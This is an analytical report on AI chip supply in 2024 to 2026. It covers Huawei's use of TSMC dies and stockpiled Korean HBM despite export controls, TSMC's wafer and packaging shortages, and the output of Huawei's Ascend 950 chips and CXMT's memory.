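The check on foundry services had already failed by October 2024, when the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei accelerator and found an Ascend 910B die made by TSMC (Bloomberg, *Huawei Technologies Latest AI Processors Were Made by TSMC*, 2024). TechInsights told TSMC before publishing, and TSMC notified the US government.

Reuters and The Information reported that Sophgo, a Chinese company, had ordered the chips from TSMC and passed them to Huawei, and that TSMC had since stopped its deliveries, according to heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*. Sophgo denied it.

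Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million dies in this way. TrendForce reported in March 2025 that sources of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, put the number at more than 2 million, which is compatible with the higher estimate. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's purchases from TSMC in 2024 came to roughly $500 million, or about $170 per die if there were 2.9 million.

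Huawei used the same die in both of its main accelerators of the period, with one in each 910B and two in each 910C. That made 2.9 million dies enough for 2.9 million 910Bs or 1.45 million 910Cs, before any losses in packaging. SMIC was struggling to make the die in volume, and Patel and colleagues think Huawei would have produced far fewer accelerators in 2024 and 2025 without this stock.

They also believe that TSMC made other Huawei parts ordered through shell companies, including network switches and a 5 nm server processor. If so, Huawei got those parts, and SMIC could use the capacity they would have taken up to make more accelerator dies.

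### The memory stockpile

Chinese buyers had months of warning before they had to deal with the HBM controls. The American plan leaked in August 2024, according to CSIS, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. The bureau announced the rule on 2 December and gave exporters until 31 December to comply.

Companies complained that the October 2022 rule came too suddenly, and the Bureau of Industry and Security replied in 2023 that waiting six months would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire machines and stockpile parts. With HBM, the leak and the compliance period together gave Chinese buyers more than four months.

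Patel and colleagues estimate that Chinese companies acquired 13 million HBM stacks in total. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, including 7 million in the few weeks between the announcement and the deadline. Samsung had failed to win much HBM business from Western accelerator designers, so it had a good reason to sell to China while it could.

Thirteen million stacks of 16 gigabytes each hold about 208 million gigabytes, as much as 720,000 Nvidia B300s, though the memory is older and slower. A 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile could supply about 1.6 million of them, the same number Patel and colleagues give. That assumes every stack went to Huawei and every package worked. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the stacks went to Huawei and 80% of the packages worked, which reduces the number to 1.04 million.

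Before the deadline, Chinese companies that were not on a restriction list could generally buy HBM legally. Patel and colleagues say Samsung's customers passed HBM on to Huawei, but it is less clear whether that was legal.

Some HBM also reached China after the deadline. Patel and colleagues thought the trade they had identified had stopped by September 2025, but that there might be other sources. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled memory was enough for about 150,000 910Cs in 2025. It infers this from unusual jumps in two Samsung distributors' revenue and calls the estimate highly speculative.

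### The teardown of the 910C

In August 2025 TechInsights (2025) announced that it had obtained a 910C and finished its first analysis, which it released only to subscribers. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) made some of the results public in October. TechInsights concluded that TSMC had made the logic dies. It also found HBM2E from Samsung in one sample and from SK Hynix in another.

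TSMC told Bloomberg that the dies appeared to be the ones TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that it had made and shipped none since then. It also said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020. SK Hynix said it had stopped dealing with Huawei in 2020, and Samsung said it had no business with restricted companies. These statements are all consistent with the teardown, because a part can change hands several times before it reaches Huawei. The teardown cannot show who the earlier owners were or when Huawei got the memory.

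These findings prove that Huawei put TSMC dies and Korean memory into at least some 910Cs, but they give little indication of how many. If TechInsights had picked two 910Cs at random from the whole production run and found TSMC dies in both, up to 78% of the run could still have had SMIC dies, at 95% confidence. With ten such samples, the limit would fall to 26%. The actual samples were not random, since a research firm has to take the chips it can get. Huawei may also have used its TSMC dies first, in which case early samples would overstate its dependence on them over the whole run.

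### How many accelerators Huawei made

Estimates of how many Ascend chips Huawei would make in 2025 differ by a factor of four. The lowest comes from Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls. He told a congressional hearing in June that Huawei could make just 200,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). The *Financial Times* had earlier reported a plan for 400,000, according to TrendForce. The two highest estimates are about 800,000.

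| Source | 2024 | 2025 | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 507,000, mostly 910Bs | 805,000, including 653,000 910Cs | Units shipped, partly a forecast for 2025 |
| Epoch AI | No figure | 800,000 | Units produced |
| *Financial Times* | 200,000, all 910Bs | 400,000, including 100,000 910Cs | Units produced, a plan for 2025 |
| Kessler | No figure | 200,000 or fewer | Production capacity |

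The sources differ partly because they count different things. The 805,000 units in Patel and colleagues' estimate contain about 1.46 million dies, because each 910C has two, so someone counting dies could report almost twice as many "chips" as someone counting finished packages. Patel and colleagues thought Huawei could get enough dies for 1.175 million units that year but would not have enough memory to finish them all. This part of their estimate is rough, because elsewhere in the same article they put the supply of dies at enough for almost 1.5 million units.

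Packaging losses widen the gap. If 80% of packages work, Huawei must start about a million to ship 805,000. CSIS's industry sources gave a figure of 75% for the 910C. TrendForce describes this as the share that had completed advanced packaging, but it sounds more like the share that still worked afterward.

Annual counts also depend on timing, because dies can wait in storage and a chip finished in December may ship in January. To work out how much memory Huawei had used, Epoch AI counts 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs made in late 2024 and 2025, a total of 910,000. That is 110,000 more than its figure for 2025 alone.

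*Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes Kessler as saying that capacity would be "at or below 200,000". If he meant accelerators with dies made in China, his number could be consistent with much larger shipments. The accelerators in Patel and colleagues' shipment figures for 2024 and 2025 contain about 2 million dies. At an 80% packaging yield, Huawei would have used about 2.5 million, which its stock of TSMC dies alone could have covered.

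But Kessler's quoted words don't limit the figure to Chinese dies, and Patel and colleagues reject 200,000 mainly because they think SMIC could make many more. Both sides also had a policy to defend. Kessler was answering lawmakers who worried that China was catching up, although he warned them against "a false sense of security". Patel and colleagues were arguing for stricter controls on HBM, which their estimates supported.

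The two highest estimates agree closely, but they are not fully independent, because Epoch AI's model also starts from 13 million HBM stacks. Still, Huawei seems to have had enough parts for about 800,000 accelerators in 2025, and the teardowns confirm that it was using imported parts. An output of several hundred thousand is therefore more plausible than 200,000, unless much of the stock stayed in storage.

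### What forecasters expected for 2026

In late 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to double its 910C output to about 600,000 in 2026 and make up to 1.6 million Ascend dies, according to Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*. The 910Cs would use 1.2 million of those dies.

Doubling to 600,000 implies that Huawei was making about 300,000 910Cs in 2025, less than half of Patel and colleagues' 653,000. The gap could arise if one source counted dies and the other counted packages, but Patel and colleagues refer to units, and there is no direct evidence that the sources counted different things.

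Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's output to fall in 2026 unless it could get more foreign HBM. They thought SMIC would have enough capacity by the end of 2025, and that the supply of memory would then limit production. They expected CXMT to make only about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They estimated that Huawei could make more than 5 million with enough memory.

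China asked the US to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but not those on lithography machines or access to TSMC. The request fits a shortage of memory, although Chinese negotiators may simply have asked for the concession they thought they could get.

Building 600,000 910Cs, the number Bloomberg gave, would take 4.8 million HBM stacks, or 6 million at an 80% packaging yield. Six million is three times what Patel and colleagues expected from CXMT, so Huawei would have needed a large reserve of foreign memory. Patel and colleagues expected that reserve to run out by the end of 2025.

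That date is less certain than they suggest. By their own count of chips, Huawei needed about 7.3 million stacks for its 2025 output at the same yield. If it had received 80% of the 13 million, it would have had about 3 million left at the end of the year, or only about 600,000 if the accelerators it shipped in 2024 had also used memory from those purchases. Huawei could also switch to a slower memory such as LPDDR, which Chinese factories could already make in quantity. Patel and colleagues dismissed that option because they thought such memory unsuitable for running leading language models at scale.

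## 2026: wafers, packaging and memory all run short

Huawei relied on stockpiles because American law cut it off from most suppliers. Nvidia, Google and Amazon could buy from almost anyone, but in 2026 they could not get enough parts either. Memory had been the scarcest input at the end of 2025. During 2026 advanced logic wafers also became scarce, and packaging capacity remained short even though TSMC was nearly doubling it.

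### Why 3 nm wafers became scarce

Spare capacity made logic chips less of a constraint in 2025. That spare capacity shrank as accelerators moved from TSMC's 5 nm process to its 3 nm process, which was already heavily used for phone processors.

Accelerators also competed for TSMC's wafers with CPUs, the general-purpose processors that work alongside them. Nearly all CPU designers use TSMC. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, had revived demand for CPUs. He said the company was dividing its wafers among customers to keep the numbers of CPUs and accelerators in balance.

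Some memory also needs 3 nm wafers. In April TrendForce listed HBM base dies among the uses of the 3 nm process. The base die is the bottom layer of an HBM stack and connects the memory above it to the rest of the package. A shortage of logic wafers can therefore limit the supply of memory.

TSMC was also slow to expand 3 nm production because it had historically stopped adding capacity to a process node once the node reached its target size, according to TrendForce. It made an exception for 3 nm only when AI demand kept rising.

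Output grew quickly. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, TSMC's revenue rose from $40.2 billion to $46.7 billion, and the 3 nm share of its wafer revenue rose from 30% to 33%. If wafers made up the same share of total revenue in both quarters, 3 nm revenue rose by about 28%. Revenue from 5 nm fell by about 1%. This is consistent with TSMC converting 5 nm machines to 3 nm, although higher prices may explain part of the difference.

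### How much of the 3 nm supply goes to AI

TSMC does not publish AI's share of its 3 nm wafers, but its results allow a rough estimate for accelerators.

Accelerators made up a high-teens percentage of TSMC's revenue in 2025. In January TSMC expected accelerator revenue to grow by a mid-to-high-50s percentage a year over five years, and in July Wei said the outlook had strengthened. TSMC expects its total revenue to grow by about 44% in 2026. If accelerator revenue grows by 55% to 100%, it will make up roughly a fifth to a quarter of the total. That share of third-quarter revenue would be $9.3 billion to $11.7 billion.

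Part of this money pays for packaging. TSMC expected packaging to bring in a low-teens percentage of its 2026 revenue, according to StatementDog's summary of the January call, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. At 13%, packaging revenue would be about $6 billion for the third quarter. If nearly all of it came from accelerators, their designers spent $3.3 billion to $5.7 billion on logic wafers.

Assuming wafers bring in 85% of TSMC's revenue, its 3 nm wafers brought in about $13 billion in the quarter. Accelerators would then have taken 25 to 45% of those wafers, even if every accelerator were made on 3 nm. If a third of the packaging revenue came from phones and other products, the upper figure would rise to nearly 60%.

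The share for accelerators is probably well below these upper figures, because several accelerators still use 5 nm. The share for AI as a whole is higher, since it also includes CPUs, networking chips and base dies. By either measure, far fewer wafers were left to buy away from other customers than in 2025. Smartphones still brought in 21% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter, but high-performance computing, which includes accelerators, CPUs and networking chips, accounted for about 80% of the growth in revenue since the previous quarter.

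### TSMC's new factories

TSMC now plans four new 3 nm fabs. The Chinese transcript of the October call in 张 gives their dates, and Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) gives the same date for the newest fab.

| 3 nm fab | Start of volume production | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, first addition | First half of 2027 | On schedule in October |
| Arizona, second fab | Third quarter of 2027 | Slightly earlier than planned |
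| Tainan, second addition | First half of 2028 | Announced in October |
| Japan, second fab | 2028 | Switched to 3 nm |

If the Tainan additions take one to two more years to reach full output, as Wei's rule of thumb suggests, the first would get there in 2028 or 2029 and the second in 2029 or 2030. Little of this capacity will help anyone who wants accelerators in 2027.

The 2 nm process may ease the shortage of 3 nm wafers sooner. TSMC expects its annual 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027, according to 张. Phone processors that move to 2 nm free up 3 nm wafers for other customers, though AI chip designers want 2 nm wafers too.

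Analysts expect TSMC to invest much more in 2027 than the $60 billion to $64 billion planned for 2026. 张 reports forecasts of $85 billion from Goldman Sachs, $90 billion from UBS and an average of $75 billion in a Bloomberg survey. These sums overstate the growth in capacity because machine prices are also rising. Wei told investors in July that this was the second reason for raising the 2026 budget, after demand.

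In July, Wendell Huang said that TSMC did not foresee any bottlenecks in its expansion plans, but in October he described a tight supply of machines.

### Whether the gap will close

In January Wei expected the gap between demand and supply to narrow in 2028 and 2029. In June he said that TSMC was "trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). By October the outlook was worse, or at least less certain.

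Two reports of TSMC's October call differ on whether the shortage will worsen. According to 박, TSMC expected supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reported that Wei could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their forecasts while TSMC was expanding. The reports could both be right if Wei was talking about the years after 2027.

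TSMC had an incentive to sound confident, because Asian chip stocks were falling that day, as 박 reported, on fears that AI companies would slow down or run out of money. But TSMC, which now checked cloud companies' finances and electricity supply as well as their data centres, still found more demand than it could meet.

The size of the gap is unclear. On the July call, a Deutsche Bank analyst said he and his colleagues assumed demand for 3 nm and more advanced wafers was 30 to 50% above what TSMC could supply. He asked whether the real figure was much larger. Wei gave no number but called it "a very big gap".

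Even if we knew the size of the gap, we could not predict when the shortage would end, because that depends so much on how fast demand grows. Another analyst on the call said that TSMC had shown plans for combined 3 nm and 5 nm capacity to grow by 25% a year from 2022 to 2027, and Wei replied that the figure was now bigger. Suppose capacity grows by 25% a year and demand starts 40% above supply. If demand stays flat, the gap closes in about a year and a half. If demand grows by 20% a year, closing it takes more than eight years, and if demand grows by more than 25% a year, the gap never closes. Wei expected strong demand until about 2029 or 2030, though he was unsure whether it would dip before then.

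### Packaging doubles and is still short

Press and analyst estimates put CoWoS capacity at about 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, up from 65,000 to 75,000 a year earlier. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), an AI-translated summary of a report by Taiwan's TechNews, gives this estimate and a planned 260,000 by 2028. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites a TrendForce range of 120,000 to 140,000 for the end of 2026. If capacity rises steadily from 130,000 to 260,000 over the two years to the end of 2028, it will be about 195,000 at the end of 2027.

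TrendForce expected the shortfall in CoWoS to narrow from about 20% early in 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year. But in July Wei said packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth".

The two claims are compatible. If the percentages are shares of demand, a 20% shortfall with capacity of 70,000 wafers a month means customers wanted 87,500, and a 10% shortfall with capacity of 130,000 means they want about 144,000. The percentage shortfall halves, but the missing capacity falls only from 17,500 to about 14,400 wafers a month, so a customer waiting for some of those wafers would hardly notice the improvement.

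Packages are also getting bigger. In October Wei said that TSMC was mass-producing packages with five times the area of one lithography exposure, and was developing versions with nine and 14 times that area (张). Ignoring waste at the edge, a wafer has room for 16 interposers of the five-exposure size but only nine of the nine-exposure size. If every customer switched from the smaller size to the larger between 2026 and 2028, doubling the number of wafers would increase the number of packages by only about an eighth. Each package would hold more logic and memory, so computing power could still grow much faster than the number of packages.

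TSMC is considering raising its CoWoS prices by up to 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. The article relies on TrendForce, which cites supply-chain sources and local media, and TSMC has not confirmed the plan. The increase would make little difference to buyers. Epoch AI put the cost of packaging a B200 at $1,100, so a 20% rise would add $220 to a chip that sells for about $32,000.

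Delivery times for equipment matter more. Tom's Hardware reports that they have stretched to eight months, so a machine ordered in November 2026 would arrive in July 2027 and then need installing. Testing machines are also in short supply. Wei said in July that TSMC had to spend more of its budget on them because some customers' products needed many more.

### Memory makers and Nvidia's approved list

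HBM remained scarce too. The consultancy Cortex Advisory argues in a TechSoda note that the binding constraint moved from packaging to HBM allocation in the first half of 2026.

Before an accelerator designer can switch to another maker's HBM, it has to check that the stack's connections and timing match its chip and that the two work together in the finished package. In June Nvidia certified three suppliers of HBM4, the memory used in its new Rubin accelerators. According to early supply-chain estimates in the note, SK Hynix's share of the Rubin business is 60 to 70% and Samsung's is 20 to 30%, which leaves at most 20% for Micron. In the note's forecast for all HBM, SK Hynix's share falls from about 59% to 50% in 2026 and Samsung's rises from about 20% to 28%.

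Cortex Advisory concludes that certification by Nvidia now matters more to a memory maker than the ability to produce more. That may be true of competition among the three suppliers, but it explains less about total supply. Certifying Samsung increases the number of accelerators only if its HBM capacity would otherwise have sat idle or been used for something else. Once all three are certified, only more wafers, more cleanrooms or better yields can add much to supply.

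Memory makers' profits are better evidence of scarcity. In July Wei joked that he was jealous of a memory company with an 86% gross margin. TSMC's own gross margin had just reached 67.7%, up from about 60% in 2025.

Buyers seem to expect the shortage to last. On 1 September AsiaAI.FYI reported that Samsung had committed 70% of its memory capacity until 2031 and that Nvidia still faced shortages. The 70% covers all memory, so the share for HBM could be different. Buyers might also sign such contracts as insurance, without being sure that memory will be scarce for five years. Even so, the capacity Samsung has promised until 2031 will not be available to a newcomer in 2028. Digitimes, a Taiwanese trade newspaper, reported in September that Micron also saw long-term deals and custom designs changing the memory market.

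### Which input limits output

In 2026, informed people variously named wafers, packaging and memory as the main problem. TSMC's management said in January that its wafer supply was holding back AI more than electricity was, according to StatementDog. Cortex Advisory named high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the main problem. In July, Wei said that packaging was limiting his customers and that the gap was bigger there. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that 3 nm wafers, 2 nm wafers and CoWoS packaging were all in short supply in September.

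Wei's comments on packaging deserve the most weight for mid-2026, because they went slightly against his own interest. When an analyst asked about Intel's rival packaging method, Wei said he welcomed it because it would let customers package more of TSMC's wafers. TSMC earns most of its revenue from wafers, so it would gain from outside packaging if customers had, or could get, more wafers than TSMC could package, which was evidently true of at least some of them.

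This is consistent with the shortage of 3 nm wafers. One designer may have a large wafer allocation but be waiting for packaging, while another has a packaging slot but no wafers. Chips made on 5 nm also need CoWoS but do not compete directly for 3 nm wafers.

Cortex Advisory's case that HBM is the single limit is weaker. It assumes that the packaging shortage had eased, but the shortfall had hardly changed. Still, Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 already showed almost no spare HBM, and the reported contracts with Samsung suggest that memory was still tight. Wei's comments do not settle the question. When asked about the wafer gap, he began to compare it with something else, then stopped and said he did not want to comment on memory.

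All three inputs were probably close to their limits, so which one was tightest matters less than it did in 2023. Suppose there was enough packaging for 100,000 accelerators a month, enough logic for 105,000 and enough memory for 110,000. Increasing packaging by 20% would raise output by only 5% before logic ran out. Increasing logic as well would add another 5% before memory ran out. In 2023, by contrast, TSMC had idle 5 nm lines, so more packaging led directly to more chips.

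Packaging is also the fastest of the three to expand. TSMC nearly doubled CoWoS capacity in 2026, while most of its new 3 nm fabs will reach full output between 2028 and 2030. If packaging keeps growing at close to this rate, wafers and memory are more likely to limit accelerator production in 2027 and 2028.

### Who gets the scarce supply

A shortage normally raises prices until some buyers give up, but TSMC keeps its prices below that point. Wei said in July that he would like to charge four or five times as much, but that his customers could not survive such a sudden increase and he did not want to squeeze them out of the market. He presented this restraint as a reason to trust the company. However, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* that supply-chain sources thought TSMC was becoming more open about its bargaining power.

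If TSMC does not allocate wafers by price, it largely allocates them by how early customers commit. A company that first approaches TSMC in 2026, even with money and a finished design, is asking for capacity planned for other customers.

TSMC's checks on demand also favour big customers. Google and Amazon can point to their own data centres, while a start-up may not know who will buy its accelerators until it has some to show. TSMC is probably right to trust the start-up's forecast less, but the start-up then gets fewer wafers to make the chips it needs to win buyers.

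Chen reported in September that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced wafers and packaging, but the allocation can change. Amazon, itself a leading firm, had sent TSMC more AI chip designs, and its chip division, Annapurna, had received more 3 nm capacity. In July an analyst suggested that TSMC depended more on its five largest customers than ever before. Wei was not worried, and said that there were many new companies in AI and some customers were growing very fast.

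Memory adds another barrier. HBM suppliers have a limited number of engineers and test lines, so large orders are presumably a better use of their time. Long contracts, like the ones Samsung has reportedly signed, reserve future output for buyers who can commit to years of purchases. Nvidia, which already orders many parts well in advance, can easily make that commitment.

An accelerator can't be finished until all its inputs arrive, which makes shortages even harder on a small designer. For example, a company with customers for 20,000 accelerators, each with two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, might secure all 40,000 logic dies and all the packaging it needs, but only 64,000 of the 160,000 stacks. It could then finish only 8,000 accelerators and would have to store the other 24,000 logic dies. Nvidia could move scarce memory to its most profitable product, but a company with one product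 has no other use for the idle dies.

### What the alternatives can deliver

Other packaging companies can help soonest. AsiaAI.FYI reported in September that CoWoS work was spilling over to Amkor and UMC. Nvidia placed orders with both companies in 2023, but that did not end the shortage then. ASE is in a similar position, and Wei cited it in July as proof that packaging and wafer production are separate businesses, saying that otherwise ASE would be competing with TSMC for wafers too. These companies can finish more accelerators only for customers who already have both logic dies and HBM.

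Intel's EMIB-T is a more ambitious substitute. EMIB methods connect neighbouring dies through small silicon bridges embedded in the package's base, instead of placing one large silicon interposer under all of them. According to AsiaAI.FYI, Intel is offering EMIB-T mainly for custom AI chips from customers such as Google and Amazon, which have good reason to try it because Nvidia takes so much of TSMC's packaging. Wei said that the technology looked good, "according to the newspaper", that he hoped it would succeed, and that TSMC would do whatever it could to help customers who ran into problems with it. Intel still has to show that it can package large accelerators in volume with good yields, so buyers can't count on much extra output in 2027. Even if it succeeds, EMIB-T customers would still depend on TSMC for wafers.

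A second source of wafers would matter more, but it is further away. SemiWiki, an industry website, argues that TSMC's 3 nm process has no competition among foundries. That may be too strong, because Samsung and Intel both have advanced processes and financial backing. An analyst on the July call noted Samsung's huge memory profits and the American government's support for Intel. Wei replied that switching foundries takes about five years in all.

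Wei has an interest in discouraging customers from leaving, and a chip designer that had already begun work with Samsung or Intel would need less time. But a company that only began that work in late 2026 would get few wafers before about 2030, or 2031 by Wei's estimate. A rival building more fabs will also need more EUV machines from ASML.

Terafab is the most uncertain of these projects. 郑 reported that Tesla and SpaceX, both led by Elon Musk, launched it to make their own chips. In October Wei confirmed that TSMC was discussing whether it could use some of Terafab's capacity. He said that several kinds of partnership were possible, but that TSMC would have to operate the factory. TSMC was also looking at sites in Texas for its own plants, according to 张.

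A partnership would give Terafab the experience it lacks, but would make it more like another TSMC plant than an independent supplier. Even with a partner, if construction began in early 2027 and took the usual two to three years, the building would be ready in 2029 or 2030, and full production would follow between 2030 and 2032.

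## 2026: what China's chipmakers can produce as imported stocks run out

Chinese chipmakers were also short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026, and had far fewer suppliers to buy it from. Huawei began the year with some of its foreign HBM left and a new accelerator, the Ascend 950, which it had designed around parts that Chinese factories could supply.

### Where the memory for 1.5 million chips comes from

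Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It calculated this by adding up how many chips each source of memory can support. It puts the total at 880,000 H100-equivalents, which the last column of the table splits according to the chips' ratings.

| Chip | Memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
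| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Each 950 counts as about half an H100, so the 1.07 million 950s account for 540,000 of the total H100 equivalents. That leaves 340,000 for the 910Cs, or 0.79 per chip. The older 910C counts for more than the 950 partly because its two logic dies are much larger and partly because Epoch AI rates it on sixteen-bit arithmetic.

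Huawei's computing power therefore rises by only about half in 2026, although the number of chips it makes nearly doubles. Its 2025 output was roughly 575,000 H100-equivalents, using the mix of chips that Patel and colleagues gave for that year and counting a one-die 910B as half a 910C.

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Measured in H100 equivalents, Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% across Epoch AI's confidence intervals. The gap is this large because Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and its average chip has six to seven times the rated speed.

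Half of the model's units are less certain than the rest. The figure of 750,000 950PRs comes from a sales plan reported by Tom's Hardware, so it reflects what Huawei hoped to ship. The *Wall Street Journal* also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million accelerators, which matches the model's total, but this is weak support if both reports draw on the same plan.

The smuggling estimate is the most speculative part of the model because it rests on two distributors' revenue. Epoch AI thinks the remaining stockpile could support 280,000 910Cs. It adds 150,000 because memory smuggled in 2025 would have left that much more of the stockpile unused, and it expects smuggling in 2026 to support the 80,000 950DTs. Smuggling makes little difference to the comparison with Nvidia. Without any, Huawei would make about 1.27 million chips, or 720,000 H100-equivalents, which is still about 3% of Nvidia's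 output.

Chips with foreign memory make up a third of the units in the table but 43% of the computing power. Under the model's assumptions, Huawei uses up its stockpile of foreign memory during the year. With Chinese memory alone, the same factories would have produced about 990,000 chips with the combined computing power of 500,000 H100s.

### One logic die, two kinds of memory

Huawei found a way to build most of its new chips without HBM. Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, announced in a speech two versions of the 950 that have the same logic die but different memory (Xu 2025, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*). The 950PR was due in the first quarter of 2026 and the 950DT in the fourth.

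The division follows from how a language model answers a question. It first reads the whole prompt (prefill), then generates the answer one token at a time (decode). During prefill, the chip can process thousands of tokens together, so it reads each of the model's weights from memory once and uses it for all of them. During decode, it has to read the weights again for every new token.

Suppose a model has 80 billion weights of one byte each and needs two operations per weight for each token. Processing a 5,000-token prompt then takes 800 trillion operations, or 0.8 seconds at the 950's rated speed. The 950PR can read the 80 gigabytes of weights in 0.05 seconds at 1,600 gigabytes a second. The 950DT can read them in 0.02 seconds at 4,000 gigabytes a second, but the 0.03 seconds saved hardly matters when the arithmetic takes 0.8 seconds.

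During generation, the 950PR takes the same 0.05 seconds for each token, so it can produce at most 20 tokens a second for one user. The 950DT can produce at most 50. The arithmetic for one token takes less than a thousandth of a second, so both chips spend nearly all their time waiting for memory. An operator can reduce this waste by serving many users each time the chip reads the weights, though the chip must then also read the stored data from every user's conversation.

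Xu described the 950PR's memory as low-cost HBM that Huawei developed itself. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the cheaper memory common in phones, because a purported photograph shows the memory modules too far from the logic dies for HBM. By early 2026, CXMT could also make LPDDR in quantity but was producing very little HBM. CXMT may instead have designed a memory between the two for Huawei.

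In 2025, Patel and colleagues judged slower memory unsuitable for running leading models at scale. They were right about generation, but they did not account for using different chips for the two stages. A buyer of 950PRs still needs other chips to generate the answers. The 910C can do that, since it has twice the 950PR's memory bandwidth. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 750,000 950PRs and 750,000 chips better suited to generation, but 430,000 of the latter will be 910Cs, which depend on stockpiled foreign memory. Once that memory runs out, Huawei could still make 950PRs, but its customers could have too few generation chips to pair with them.

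### The 950DT arrives

The 950DT reached customers on time, and a few got it early. Huawei and China Telecom opened a cluster in Shanghai in September 2026 with room for 1,024 of the chips, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), a Russian report based largely on the *South China Morning Post*. Another cluster, in the southern port of Shantou, began operating in November. It cost about $150 million and serves foreign customers, who send their data to China through undersea cables and get the model's output back.

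Huawei was also selling 950s as part of larger machines called supernodes, which use fast links to make many accelerators work as one computer. On 17 September its rotating chairman, Wang Tao, said that supernodes built with 950s had entered large-scale commercial use (杨, 2026, *2026华为全联接大会*). He also said that Huawei had installed more than 1,000 Ascend supernodes. That total includes older models, of which Huawei had already installed more than 300 a year earlier, so it is a poor guide to how many use 950s.

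Huawei's cloud division began renting out clusters of Ascend 950 chips in China on 30 September and abroad on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). TechNode does not specify which version of the chip the clusters use.

Epoch AI's estimate of 320,000 950DTs in 2026 is much harder to confirm. The Shanghai cluster accounts for at most 0.3% of it. At $20,000 per chip, the price Epoch AI assumes, the entire Shantou budget would have bought 7,500 chips, a little over 2% of the estimate.

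DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory, could take much of the supply. It plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is half of Epoch AI's figure for the year, but the data centre was still under construction in September, and Huawei may deliver many of the chips later.

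The number of chips also depends on how much memory each one uses. Xu announced the 950DT with 144 gigabytes, but Huawei also lists a 96-gigabyte version, and Epoch AI assumes that all of the 2026 chips will be that smaller version. The same memory supply would be enough for only about 213,000 of the 144-gigabyte chips, and DeepSeek's order would then take three-quarters of them.

### How much HBM CXMT can make

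The smaller, 96-gigabyte version suits what CXMT can probably manufacture. Both versions have four HBM stacks, but those in the smaller one most likely have eight memory dies each instead of twelve, which makes them easier to produce. Each stack still has to deliver 1,000 gigabytes a second to reach the total of 4,000, and the old Samsung memory in the stockpile is too slow for that.

CXMT entered HBM from a reasonably strong position. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that its ordinary memory was only a couple of years behind the three leading manufacturers'. CXMT had stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024, and Japanese suppliers could still sell it the machines for making the vertical connections through each die. American rules restrict the best machines for bonding the dies together, but Patel and colleagues thought older ones would also work, more slowly but at little extra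 cost. Chinese packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu were also learning to stack CXMT's dies, work that the Korean and American manufacturers do themselves.

Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis forecasts in which CXMT starts 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. If the increase is steady, CXMT starts about 86,000 wafers between January and July 2026. Wafers take five months to become finished accelerators, so those started after July are not finished until 2027. Even with a few wafers from late 2025 added, the 2026 total is far below the 360,000 that CXMT would start in a full year at the end-of-2026 rate. Epoch AI says that allowing for the growth during the year and the lag cuts its estimate of Huawei's output with Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

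Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 950DTs implies about as much memory from CXMT as Patel and colleagues' earlier forecast. They forecast two million stacks, or 32 million gigabytes at the 910C's 16 gigabytes per stack. Epoch AI's 950DTs would need 1.2 million stacks of 24 gigabytes if 80% of packages work. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets three-quarters of CXMT's HBM and all the output of XMC, a smaller company that makes a tenth as much as CXMT. CXMT would then have to make about 1.4 million stacks, or 34 million gigabytes. The estimates agree partly because both start from SemiAnalysis's research, but they do show that the change from the 910C to the 950DT has not altered the underlying amount of memory.

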